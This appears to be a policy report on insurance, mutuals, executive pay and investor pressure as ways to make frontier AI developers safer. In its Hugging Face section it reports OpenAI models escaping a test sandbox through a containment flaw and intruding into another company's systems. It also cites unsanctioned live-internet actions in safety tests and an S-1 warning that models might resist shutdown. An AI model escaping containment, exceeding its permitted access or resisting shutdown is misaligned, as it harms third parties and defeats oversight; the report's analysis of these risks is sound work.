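OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's policy, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies like these.

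Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it doesn't bring in an outsider with a reason to question the company's safety practices.

Developers also limit their exposure through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and its competitors use similar terms. The main exception is that the big developers protect their customers against copyright and similar claims. But a contract cannot limit what a developer owes to people who are not party to it, and they would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

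Ordinary policies would not help much with a catastrophe either. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

### Damage to oneself and harm to others

An AI insurer that copied NEIL exactly would pay developers for a fire in a data centre, the theft of a model or a week offline. Developers already have strong reasons to prevent those losses, and they can buy ordinary property insurance for some of them. Most advocates of AI insurance are mainly worried about harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

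The difference affects what the insurer does to save money. NEIL can limit its losses from damaged plants only by preventing damage, charging more or covering less. A liability insurer can also help its customer avoid paying the victims by fighting the claim in court or making sure the customer has the right paperwork.

An insurer's temptation to keep safety standards low depends on liability law. In most accident lawsuits, a victim must prove negligence, and courts often judge a company's care against common practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering a whole industry under that rule might prefer low standards, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, removes this incentive. Nuclear operators already face a form of strict liability, because the Price-Anderson Act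 lets neighbours claim without proving fault, but US law has no similar rule for AI developers.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion would have cost an insurer

The intrusion in July 2026 shows how the two kinds of cover differ. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, with their safety restrictions switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They took credentials and moved through the company's internal computers for most of four days. CSIS reports that no customer data was affected.

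Hugging Face therefore bore the immediate loss. It had to find the intruder and presumably replace credentials and check its systems, though CSIS gives no figure for the cost. OpenAI also had to investigate, and its reputation suffered, but its equipment was undamaged.

The table shows which policies might have paid. It is based on how such policies usually work, because the two companies' own policies do not appear to be public.

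| Policy | Could it have paid? |
|---|---|
| A cyber policy held by Hugging Face | Probably, for investigation and repairs, if the wording covered intrusions by AI agents |
| OpenAI's errors and omissions policy | Possibly, if Hugging Face sued and proved negligence |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | Probably not, because the intrusion caused no injury or physical damage |
| OpenAI's cyber policy | Possibly, but few such policies cover harm that a company's AI does to others |
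| A mutual like NEIL | Only for OpenAI's own losses |
| A liability insurer like ANI | Yes, if OpenAI was legally liable and the policy covered the incident |

Coverage could depend on small differences in policy wording. After the intrusion, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If a user must be an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover a company whose own AI agent does something unintended. On 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI admitted its role, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

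Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider AI community. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the request. The $100 million was less than OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance cover, but liability policies usually pay only what a company legally owes, so they probably would not pay for a goodwill gesture.

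An insurer with inspection rights might have done more good before the test than after it. NEIL could raise the South Texas plant's premium about a month after writing to the company about a fault. An AI insurer with similar powers could require developers to have outsiders check the containment before any hacking test. It could also learn from near misses. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

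### Trout's case for a mandate

Trout has made the most detailed argument for insuring AI developers as the nuclear industry insures its plants. The usual explanation for why developers might take too little care is that they are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout tested this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but that some start-ups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, could not. His figures are from 2025 and both companies are much larger now, so his doubts about them carry less weight.

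He thinks other pressures matter more. Developers are racing for market share. Each pays the full cost of its safety research but shares the benefits with competitors, and an accident at one would damage them all. Young companies also tend to be overconfident.

An insurer that covers the whole industry could correct some of this. A post on the site of LawAI, a legal research institute, explains the idea with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street takes that benefit into account, while the homeowner has little reason to.

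Trout then compares two ways of requiring insurance. One is a law that could make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. He expects insurers would compete for this business, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use their captives, so little would change.

He prefers a mandate that would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes, but each would need about $2 billion or more of it. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a captive insurer covering only its parent company would not qualify.

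The large sums and small number of customers are meant to make the insurer examine each company closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more scrutiny than smaller ones. With $2 billion at stake on each of a few companies, hiring specialists to examine each one would make financial sense. A single insurer would also keep the benefit of its own safety research, because no competitor could use the results to undercut its prices.

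No ordinary insurer would offer that much. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the market to fail somewhere past $500 million, well short of $2 billion. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and to threaten them with a compulsory pool if they do not. Such a pool, called a joint underwriting association, is one in which the state makes insurance companies share the risk. The mutual should be cheaper for developers because it would return its surplus to them. They could also lend it engineers, as utilities lend staff to INPO.

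Unlike NEIL, the mutual would have no established body to rate its members, so it would have to hire its own inspectors or pay for outside ones. But INPO was founded only a year before NEIL, so the mutual need not wait for an AI rating system to be in place. An insurer with $2 billion at risk would demand more from ratings than anyone who uses them now.

Trout works for AIUC, though he says it did not fund the research. AIUC insures AI agents, not catastrophes at frontier developers, so the mandate would not directly increase sales of its current product, but it could create demand for its standards and risk models. AIUC's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that he expected insurance for AI agents to become a big business.

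### The warning from cyber insurance

The best evidence against Trout comes from insurance against cyberattacks, which resembles AI insurance more closely than nuclear insurance does. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied the record of cyber insurance for lessons about AI. According to CSIS, they concluded that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover, asked little of their customers, and did not consistently enforce what they asked. They also reimbursed customers for ransoms so routinely that they arguably helped finance the criminals.

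*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI site, argues instead that insurers' questionnaires and discounts pushed many companies to improve their security. The post cites no data, so Schwarcz and Wolff's study deserves more weight.

Trout's figures help explain how insurers could make money without making anyone safer. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year. They had priced the risk of the whole market well enough to profit, and had protected themselves with exclusions. Trout accepts that this is little evidence of whether careless customers paid more than careful ones, as they must if insurance is to give customers an incentive to be careful.

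CSIS blames the failure on a lack of information. Cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, never systematically pooled their data on attacks and did not agree on standards that an auditor could check. NEIL, by contrast, has inspectors, its own engineering standards and access to INPO's evaluations. The cyber market also had many insurers, so a company could have one insurer pay to improve its security and then switch to a cheaper one.

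Trout's mandate would avoid some of these problems by having one insurer with a few very large customers, but AI changes as quickly as cyber risk does. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that the time between someone disclosing a software flaw and an attacker exploiting it fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Inspecting AI developers every two years, as happens at nuclear plants, would miss most of the important changes.

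Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers could tell which developers are riskier. Trout replies that insurers can make specific precautions a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with extra login checks. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding too fast. That would depend on how large the premium is.

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. CSIS wants something similar, so they agree on the first step but disagree about what insurers would do with the data.

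### What $2 billion of cover would cost

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. But that quote was for limits of a few hundred million dollars, and no insurer appears to have priced a $2 billion policy. The price could be higher, because so much capital is hard to find, or lower if a mutual provided the cover and returned its surplus to its members.

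Whether a developer could afford the premium depends on its size. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion a year, the premium would be 0.2 to 0.3 percent of revenue, or about a day's worth. It would have been 6 to 10 percent for Anthropic, based on Trout's 2025 figure of about $2 billion a year, and would be 12 to 20 percent for a developer with revenue of $1 billion. A mandate might therefore need to scale with the size of the company.

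The cover would be expensive compared with other insurance. ANI's average premium is 0.3 percent of its limit, and the rate for AI cover would be 20 to 33 times as high.

Chernick and colleagues' 1981 method gives a rough estimate of the risk such a price implies. Suppose 70 percent of the premium is left after expenses and every claim uses up the whole $2 billion. The insurer would then break even if each developer had a 4 to 7 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. With five developers, it would pay out in full about once every three to five years. Insurers probably don't think the danger is that high. They charge more for risks they don't understand, and the extra may reflect their ignorance more than the danger from AI.

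| | Average nuclear site, ANI | AI developer, at Trout's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Annual premium | about $1.5 million | $120 million to $200 million |
| Premium as a share of the limit | 0.3% | 6% to 10% |
| Gap between best and worst rating | $750,000 | $60 million to $100 million |

The last row assumes that an AI insurer would copy ANI's reported range, from a 20 percent credit to a 30 percent surcharge. The gap between the lowest and highest premiums would be $60 million to $100 million, which the imagined developer, with revenue of $60 billion a year, would take in within 9 to 15 hours. A developer that feared losing customers to a competitor would be unlikely to delay a release by a month to save that much. For the same reason, a premium based on a company's size would do little to slow its growth, which weakens Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff.

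The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more than its surcharges, as it seems to at nuclear plants. If a developer could not legally train a frontier model without insurance, the insurer could insist on better containment or a delay, and the developer could not pay a surcharge instead. That would give a private insurer power over a very valuable industry, which is one reason governments might want to keep the final say.

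Insurers could also get the price badly wrong. Trout found that in past catastrophes, insurers did reasonably well with dangers they had thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11 attacks, US insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. An AI insurer might likewise do well against the catastrophes that researchers already discuss but fail against one that nobody has imagined.

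### Other schemes for sharing the risk

Several writers have proposed different arrangements, and they disagree most about who should pay for the largest losses.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Who would pay first | Who would pay for the largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | A few frontier developers | A mutual or compulsory pool, for about $2 billion or more | The developer, as far as it could |
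| Stetler | Frontier developers | Private insurers and an industry pool | The federal government |
| AIUC-led report | Developers and insurers | Private insurers, for about $500 million | An industry pool of tens of billions, then the federal government |
| Afroze | AI suppliers and large users, by sector | A mutual for each sector | All the mutuals together, then reinsurers |

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The AIUC-led report outlines a scheme closer to the Price-Anderson Act, in which an industry pool would pay for losses too large for private insurers.

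Nuclear operators help pay for a disaster at another company's plant, so they have a reason to care how that plant is run. If AI developers shared only routine losses, while taxpayers covered disasters, they would have the least reason to watch one another where the danger is greatest. The government could restore some of that incentive by charging developers for its cover. Stetler's paper is a working draft that other scholars have not reviewed.

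In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) uses shipping as a model. British shipowners began forming mutuals in 1855 because ordinary insurers would not cover their liability for injured crew or damage to other people's property. Twelve of these "protection and indemnity clubs" now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million and buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. The clubs are a better precedent than NEIL in one respect, because they pay for harm to others. They also insure shipowners who compete with each other, and they can charge more or refuse cover if a shipowner ignores their safety rules.

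Afroze proposes separate AI mutuals for finance, health care and employment. AI suppliers would have to join, as would large users, such as an organisation that makes more than 10,000 hiring decisions a year with AI. Each mutual would pay claims up to $50 million and share larger ones, up to $500 million, with the others. Victims would not have to prove fault, and after paying them the mutual would recover money from members that had broken the rules. The plan groups companies by the sector in which they use AI, so it suits everyday harm, such as a biased hiring tool, better than a disaster that starts in a developer's laboratory.

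Liability law could also lead developers to form a mutual without requiring it. A post by the Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) discusses making each developer pay part of the cost of a competitor's catastrophe. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another and might insure themselves together. The largest US law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete and can buy ordinary insurance.

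Some harms would be too large for any of these schemes to cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) suggests that the government insure developers against them and charge a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the danger in a survey designed to reward honest answers. The fee would work like a tax on risk, since no payout could compensate anyone for the worst outcomes.

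AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another source of money, the catastrophe bond. Investors put up cash as collateral, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money. These bonds could raise more capital than insurers are willing to offer, but bondholders are less likely than a mutual to send engineers to inspect a developer.

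### A crash-test institute for AI

Car insurers have influenced safety without insuring carmakers. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout and colleagues credit its ratings and campaign for airbags with part of the 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. They do not estimate how large a part, and some of the fall came before 1959.

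Insurers fund the crash-test institute, and they lose money if its ratings are too generous because they pay for the crashes. INPO, by contrast, is paid by the nuclear operators it rates. AI developers would usually pay their own auditors too, which is why Weil expects leniency.

The companies that insure hospitals, banks and other businesses against mistakes made by AI could do something similar. They could jointly pay for tests of the leading models and charge a hospital less if it used a model that did well. A developer with a poor rating would lose customers. The insurers would not need a developer's permission to test a model that is already on sale.

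Such a scheme would need better information than insurers have now. A car insurer knows the make and model of every car it covers, but a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market found that insurers collected little information about their customers' use of AI and often could not tell whether a customer used it in its ordinary business. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies also have no AI claims to reduce, so as exclusions spread, fewer insurers would have a reason to pay for the tests.

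The biggest limitation of crash tests is that they examine the finished product. The Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and a buyer of those models could not have prevented it. Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos, so outside testers cannot examine it freely. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models and were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A crash-test institute might therefore help with the everyday use of AI, but a mutual insurer with inspectors would be better placed to reduce dangers that arise inside AI developers.

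### Could competing developers run a mutual together?

A mutual of AI developers would have very few members. If five joined and each paid $160 million a year, one $2 billion claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. Under a rule like NEIL's, the mutual could cover the claim by demanding up to ten times the annual premium from each member, or $8 billion in total. But that would be closer to five companies agreeing to lend one another very large sums than to insurance.

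Having few members would also give each one more reason to be careful, and to check on the other four, than it would have in a large mutual, because each would bear a fifth of any loss, including its own. But one very large developer could dominate the board, or threaten to leave if the inspectors were strict. A legal mandate that barred captives would make that threat less credible.

Losses might also come all at once, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and a defect in it could hurt all of them. Kalinich says that insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI company that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 similarly hurt many businesses at once, causing about $10 billion of damage worldwide by Afroze's figure. Trout cites estimates that insurers paid between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

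This problem is worse for companies that insure the users of AI than for a developers' mutual. If the law made the developer responsible for the harm, as it does the operator of a nuclear plant, the thousands of losses would become one large claim against one member, and the mutual would pay no more than the policy limit. Several members could still face claims at the same time if attackers found a trick that worked on all their models, or if one court ruling made every developer liable for the same practice.

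Members would also have to reveal weaknesses to an organisation owned by their competitors. An inspector might need to see how a developer trains its models or where its security is weak. One solution might be to follow the shipping clubs, where shipowners sit on the boards but professional managers assess the risks and handle the claims. An AI mutual could likewise withhold inspection reports from its directors, and hire its own engineers instead of borrowing them from members as Trout suggests. But it would then lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that make INPO effective.

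Keeping reports anonymous would not work well either. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of safety reports a year to a US government programme that removes their names, and CSIS wants a similar database for AI incidents. That could work for the many businesses that use AI, but there are only five frontier developers, so a competitor could probably guess from the details of an incident which one had reported it. Afroze adds that competitors who agreed on prices and safety rules might break antitrust law, so a mutual would need some protection from Congress.

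Lawsuits may be the hardest problem. If the mutual's inspectors criticised how a developer contains its agents, and one of those agents later disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would want the inspectors' report because it could show that the developer knew about the weakness. A developer that expected this might tell the inspectors as little as possible, and the inspectors might avoid putting their worries in writing. The court rulings that protect INPO's reports would not help, because they concern records held by the government, not documents that one side in a lawsuit demands from the other.

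Congress could pass a law keeping inspectors' reports out of court, and CSIS recommends similar protection for reports of serious AI incidents. But if victims still had to prove negligence, they would lose some of their best evidence. People living near nuclear plants need INPO's reports less, because they do not have to prove fault. If Congress protected the inspectors' reports and also made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, victims could be compensated without the reports, and developers would have less reason to hide problems from inspectors.

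## Could boards and investors tie rewards at AI companies to a safety rating?

Boards could tie executives' pay to a safety rating, but a bonus would mean little to executives who own a lot of company stock. A safety condition on share awards would have more effect on hired executives but very little on founders. Investors have less power than boards. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, buyers got a long list of dangers but no safety rating, and the founders can outvote them on most matters.

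### What companies reward now

Microsoft set the best-known precedent. In 2024, after state-backed hackers had broken into its systems, it announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress with security. Security is narrower than AI safety, because a company can keep intruders out and still lose control of its own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion. A board that copied Microsoft would also need to measure how well the company controls its agents.

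Anthropic had to disclose its executives' pay when it filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025. This included a salary of $654,167, $9.26 million in restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time, and $4.03 million in stock options. Most of the remaining $4 million went on his personal security and on buying back some of his shares. The figures include no cash bonus.

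Amodei's stock units depended on him staying at the company and on Anthropic's registration for the share sale taking effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports the same two conditions for the awards that Anthropic gave its top executives in 2026. Anthropic met the second condition when it listed, so the executives now only have to stay. Neither condition concerns safety, but the second shows that Anthropic's board will make share awards depend on something the company has to achieve.

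OpenAI has no listed shares, so it does not have to publish a proxy statement. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Its IPO filing should show whether its board rewards safety.

### Who decides on pay

At Anthropic, the board's compensation committee oversees executive pay. Its chair is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined the board in April 2026, Financial Express reports. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, he also sits on the board's safety and risk committee. Having one director who hears about safety problems and has a large say in pay would make it easier to tie pay to safety.

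The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders control the election of the other three. Together they hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The directors the Trust chose could therefore adopt a safety condition even if shareholders disliked it. They would have some reason to hesitate, since directors who are not employees will receive $325,000 in stock and $100,000 in cash a year. The Trust's chair, by contrast, gets a fixed fee.

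Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less hopeful about the Trust. He thinks it looks like a good governance body, but not one focused on AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The boards of the other developers also answer to powerful owners. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders hold about half of the votes at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A compensation committee at Meta or SpaceX would struggle to impose a safety condition that the controlling shareholder opposed.

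### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to control what its models can do, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each also promised to set up an independent board committee that will receive the reports of the internal teams and outside evaluators and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

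A committee like this could step in when an AI company's managers will not fix a problem, as a utility's directors do when INPO brings them one. But none of the Accord's four promises mentions pay. The Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six committees could receive reports that nobody can compare. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually give them a shared scale.

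Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft, which has the clearest link between pay and security, is therefore outside the agreement.

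### A safety bonus compared with the share price

Suppose Anthropic's board offered Amodei a safety bonus equal to his salary, which has been $1.38 million since July 2026. To earn it, he would have to delay a new model for a month while evaluators checked it.

Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so his holding was worth about $23.8 billion. A fall of about half a cent in the share price would offset the bonus.

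A month's delay would probably cost Amodei much more than the bonus. At $97 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, not counting options. If investors expected the delay to lose the company $1.3 billion in profit, the shares would fall by 0.1 percent, or about 10 cents, and Amodei would lose about $24 million, 17 times the bonus.

The difference is smaller for a hired executive. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, would hold options and stock units covering about 16.9 million shares if he had kept all those reported up to February 2026. The same 0.1 percent fall would cost him $1.6 million, a little more than a bonus equal to his $1.25 million salary.

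| What happens | Amodei's loss | Rao's loss |
|---|---|---|
| He misses a bonus equal to his salary | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |
| The share price falls 0.1% | $24 million | $1.6 million |
| The share price falls 1% | $238 million | $16.4 million |
| The share price falls 5% | $1.19 billion | $82 million |
| He forfeits one large share award | $167 million | $181 million |

The last row uses Amodei's 2025 stock units and Rao's 2026 ones, at $97 each.

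Money may not motivate Amodei, since Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give most of their wealth away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). But even if he counted just a tenth of his shares as his own, the bonus would offset a fall of only about 6 cents.

Owning shares can also reward caution. If a serious accident would halve the share price, a delay that lowered the price by 0.1 percent would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that accident by 0.2 percentage points. An executive with Amodei's holding has this incentive without a bonus. But he has much less financial reason to prevent accidents that mostly hurt other people, or to fix careless practices that have not yet cost the company anything.

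### Conditions on share awards

A board could attach the safety condition to share awards. Losing an award like Rao's would cost him as much as an 11 percent fall in the share price, giving him a strong reason to accept a delay that evaluators wanted. For Amodei, the equivalent fall is only 0.7 percent, so the condition might persuade him to accept a short delay but not a long one. The board would also need his agreement to attach the condition to shares he already owns.

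The board could instead make executives wait longer to receive or sell their shares. An executive who had to hold shares for five years would lose money if a release caused trouble in the third year. Anthropic's founders have accepted a much shorter restriction. They and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company agreed not to sell for up to 365 days after the listing, and most other holders for up to 180 days, with exceptions covering about 3.6 billion shares. Companies usually use these lock-ups to keep a rush of sales from lowering the share price. A longer lock-up would also let executives ignore a temporary fall in the price after they delayed a release, but not a permanent loss of customers to a competitor.

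Longer waits affect executives only through the share price, so executives might lose nothing if a model harmed people whom the company never had to compensate. Tying rewards to evaluators' findings could cover that harm, but it would need a grade, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI do not give one. The board could read their reports and use its own judgement, as Talen's did when it considered its plant's standing with INPO. It could also use the AI Safety Index, but a company can raise its score by publishing more documents.

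If $181 million depended on one judgement, executives would also be tempted to pressure the evaluators, who work in Anthropic's offices with its permission. The board could reduce that temptation by cancelling only part of an award for a mediocre result and the whole award for a very bad one.

It would also have to change existing contracts. Under agreements Anthropic made in October 2026, executives receive some share awards early if they lose their jobs in certain circumstances. Unless those agreements treated a safety failure as grounds for dismissal, an executive the board removed for such a failure might receive shares sooner than a colleague who stayed.

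### What shareholders know and what they can do

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to describe risks. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 in its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee they will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

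Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. These lists inform investors and help protect the company from lawsuits. They do not usually estimate how likely each risk is, and Anthropic's list gives no safety grade that an investor could use to compare it with xAI.

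Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic's shares could fall because of a competitor's mistake, much as one bad nuclear plant could hurt every owner. Investors worried about this would need ratings of all developers, not just the one they had invested in.

Shareholders in most listed companies can propose resolutions at the annual meeting, such as one asking the board to link pay to safety. Anthropic's founders generally hold 50.1 percent of the votes on these proposals too, so one could not pass without their support. Buyers in the offering would have little influence anyway, because the 980 million shares on sale were only about 7 percent of those outstanding.

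The founders' control also protects managers from shareholders who want them to move faster. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to bend to business pressure and to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz thinks the filing is less firm. He reads it to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow the development of more powerful AI only if the rest of the industry does too.

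### Lenders and suppliers

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so a delayed release would reduce its income but not most of its costs. Anthropic warned that slow growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

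Anthropic could still afford to wait a few months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale should bring in about $79 billion more. A developer without such reserves would be under much more pressure to release a model on time.

Some of Anthropic's financing rewards growth. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

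A lender could reward safety in the same way. Some companies already have loans whose interest rate depends on environmental targets. If the rate on the Broadcom notes were a quarter of a percentage point lower while Anthropic kept a good safety rating, Anthropic would save about $105 million a year on the full $42 billion. That is slightly more than the largest premium gap in the example of a $2 billion insurance policy, but very little for a company that had $17 billion in revenue in one quarter.

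Lenders should want more caution than shareholders, because they lose money if the company fails but earn no extra interest if it does well. But Broadcom and Google also sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they gain when it grows. A bank or bond fund that does no other business with the company would be a better source of pressure. Credit rating agencies judge whether a company will repay its debts, so they consider safety only if an accident could prevent repayment. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Mowshowitz.

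### Would investors pay more for a safer company?

Investors who own shares across the whole market have the strongest reason to tie rewards to a safety rating. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of every listed company, and a delay costs Anthropic $1.3 billion in value. If competitors gain $1 billion of that, the fund loses only $3 million overall. If the delay also cuts the chance of an accident that would cost all companies $1 trillion by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves the fund $10 million on average. An investor who owned only Anthropic shares would miss the competitors' gains and most of the benefit of the lower accident risk.

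Many of Anthropic's investors are not like that fund. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. Most of them sell chips or computing power to AI developers, or make the chips. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and Anthropic plans to spend about $110 billion on cloud computing with each of them. Early investors who intend to sell when their lock-up ends care mostly about the next few months. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 would have to buy the shares if Anthropic joined the index, whatever its safety record.

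Investors cannot protect their portfolios against human extinction. Mowshowitz points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Nobody would be left to collect on either, so an investor might pay much the same price for them whether the chance of extinction was one in a thousand or one in ten.

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that the record already shows investors ignoring safety grades. SaferAI, a group that grades how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some measurable safety thresholds with vaguer ones. It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and in the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its value has risen by more than $900 billion since the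 first cut.

The grades did not stop investors from buying. But Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, and its value might have risen even more with better grades. Now that the shares trade daily, researchers could check whether they fall relative to those of other listed developers when SaferAI or the AI Safety Index publishes a worse grade. The effect would have to be large to stand out when analysts' estimates differ as much as Morningstar's fair value of $92 a share and Melius Research's two-year target of $155.

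Some analysts do consider who controls the company. In June, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the score could fall between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing showed, among other things, how much control the founders would keep. That was the widest range of any factor it scored. But PitchBook was judging the company's structure, and a well-governed company can still have poor safeguards.

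It is hard to tell whether safety concerns affected OpenAI's recent fundraising. The company cut its target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The Hugging Face intrusion may have put off some investors. But US share indexes also hit seven-month lows in November, and investors may have worried more about OpenAI's profits than its safety.

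### Could investors use a secret rating?

A publicly traded AI developer would find it hard to copy INPO's confidentiality. US securities rules generally stop a company from giving important private information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and people who have such information may not trade on it. A board could therefore use a secret rating, as could a lender or insurer that signed a confidentiality agreement, but ordinary shareholders could not.

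The company would also have to decide whether the rating was important enough to disclose. Nuclear owners face that question too, but a single plant is often only part of a utility's business. A failing grade for how a frontier developer controls its models could affect nearly everything it sells. If the developer sold shares while keeping the grade secret, buyers might sue it for misleading them.

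Soon after OpenAI goes public, members of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could know something that would move the share price, because they will see results that Transluce may not publish.
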